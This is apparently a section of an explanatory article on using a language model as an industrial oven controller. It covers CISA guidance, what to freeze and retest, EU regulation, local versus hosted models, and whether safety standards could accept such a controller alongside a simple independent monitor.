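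Guidance from CISA and its partners describes where different kinds of AI fit in the layers of an industrial plant. Small predictive models typically run near the equipment, and language models in the business systems at the top. A language policy would put a language model in the local controller layer, where the guidance's only examples are lightweight predictive models.

The guidance doesn't rule out all active control, but it advises operators to limit it when no human is in the loop, to log the AI's inputs and outputs, and to return to conventional automation or manual control if performance falls below a threshold. A person can't sensibly approve 1,440 heater commands a day, so human approval for the oven would have to apply to changes in the rule or to unusual readings. The guidance recommends such intervention points and warns that problems with active AI can escalate before operators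 notice them.

The guidance also recommends checking whether an established technology already meets the need. For the one-sensor oven, the coded relay meets it. The guidance creates no legal obligations, but an operator who ignored it would find that hard to explain after an accident.

### What to freeze and record

Test results apply only to the controller that the engineer tested. Under a language policy, that controller includes much more than the English rule.

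| Part | What to record | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and template | The exact text sent, including spaces and any date | After any change |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Version and file fingerprint | After any update or further training |
| Numerical precision | Bits per parameter and compression method | After any change |
| Tokenizer | Version and file fingerprint | After any change, since the same text could reach the model as different tokens |
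| Decoding settings | Greedy decoding and token limit | After any change |
| Inference software | Versions of the program, its libraries and kernels | After any update, including answer times |
| Hardware | Processor type, memory and drivers | After any replacement, including answer times |
| Surrounding software | Output check, retries, time-out and fallback | After any change to the affected part, and fully if the prompt changes |
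| Sensor and oven | Range, number of decimals and heater power | When new readings become possible or the oven heats differently |

A file fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents. If a single bit changes, the code almost certainly changes too. A different code shows that the model's weights aren't the ones the engineer tested, but not whether they are better or worse.

For the one-sensor oven, the simplest approach is to repeat the 23-minute test of every prompt after each change. With more sensors, the engineer has to choose which prompts to test. New weights or wording require as much testing as the original approval did. A different type of processor mostly changes rounding, so the engineer could start with prompts where the model's two most likely answers had nearly equal probabilities, if earlier tests recorded them.

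With a separate monitor, these retests only have to show that the oven still dries its load properly. The strictest change control applies to the monitor's program, sensor and switch.

Under the EU AI Act, a maker that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the requirements apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The omnibus doesn't specify whether a reworded prompt or a new language model is a significant change. The safest assumption is that a new language model is, since it could change every command.

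The Machinery Regulation's category of "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't plan, that add a hazard or increase a risk, and that require new protective measures. An operator's edit within a range that the manufacturer approved in advance would therefore not count, but an edit that doesn't count can still need a complete retest.

The security agencies recommend regularly updating AI models and validating them. This advice suits a model that predicts when a generator will need repair. But when engineers update a language policy, they can no longer rely on the test results for the previous version, so they should have a specific reason for each update, such as a security flaw or a known error.

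### A local model and a hosted one

If the model runs locally, the engineer can keep its exact files for as long as the oven runs, but the computer is harder to preserve. After ten years, an identical processor may be impossible to buy, and a security patch may require new inference software. Keeping spare computers and disconnecting the controller from the internet would help with both problems.

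With a hosted model, the engineer can fix the prompt and often request a named version, but the provider controls the software and hardware that run the model. Even the provider may not realise its service has changed, as with the fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. A nightly test of all 4,002 prompts would detect many such changes, but not immediately. If the service changed at 2 p.m., the oven would receive about 600 commands from an untested controller before a test at midnight.

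A provider can also retire the model. An industrial oven may run for twenty years, much longer than providers usually keep a language model available. The engineer would then have to approve a replacement by the provider's deadline, even if the old model had worked perfectly.

Contracts can reduce these risks. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask vendors whether a product can run on site without a continuous internet connection, and to keep control over switching off AI features. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If a vendor gives notice only after changing the model, the oven will already be running on an untested one, so a contract would need to require advance notice. For a safety function, the local model is the better choice.

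### Whether a language policy could perform a safety function

One view is that existing standards already exclude language policies from safety functions. Their usual methods depend on code that engineers can trace and analyse, which a language policy doesn't have. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 also lists AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at safety integrity level 2 and above.

This view is right about the usual route to approval, but the standards are less absolute than the view suggests. "Not recommended" means that an engineer who uses the technique has to justify it, and the entry covers only programs that correct faults. DO-178C also allows exhaustive input testing to replace some other checks when the software is simple and isolated. The one-sensor oven partly qualifies because an engineer can test every prompt. But a program with billions of parameters is hard to call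 simple, and the test is valid only if the same prompt always produces the same answer.

The opposing view is that assessors could approve such controllers using assurance methods designed for AI. TS 22440 covers AI inside safety functions, and EU law requires outside assessment of machine-learning safety components but doesn't ban them. Assessors could judge a language policy by its measured behaviour, including how often it errs on representative prompts and how it responds to reworded rules and faulty sensors.

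For a slow plant at level 1, the amount of testing is manageable. Supporting a claimed rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 18 million representative prompts at one a minute. A desktop computer could run them in about 71 days. Level 2 takes at least ten times as long, and no practical amount of testing could support a claim at level 4. The main question is whether an assessor will accept measured behaviour in place of an inspection of the program. That seems defensible at level 1 if the prompts are representative and the set-up does not change.

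Even so, such methods are of little use for a thermostat, because a one-line monitor that compares the temperature with 170 °C gives better protection and needs much less evidence. They would be more useful for safety functions that nobody can write as a short program, such as recognising from a camera image that a person has stepped in front of a robot.
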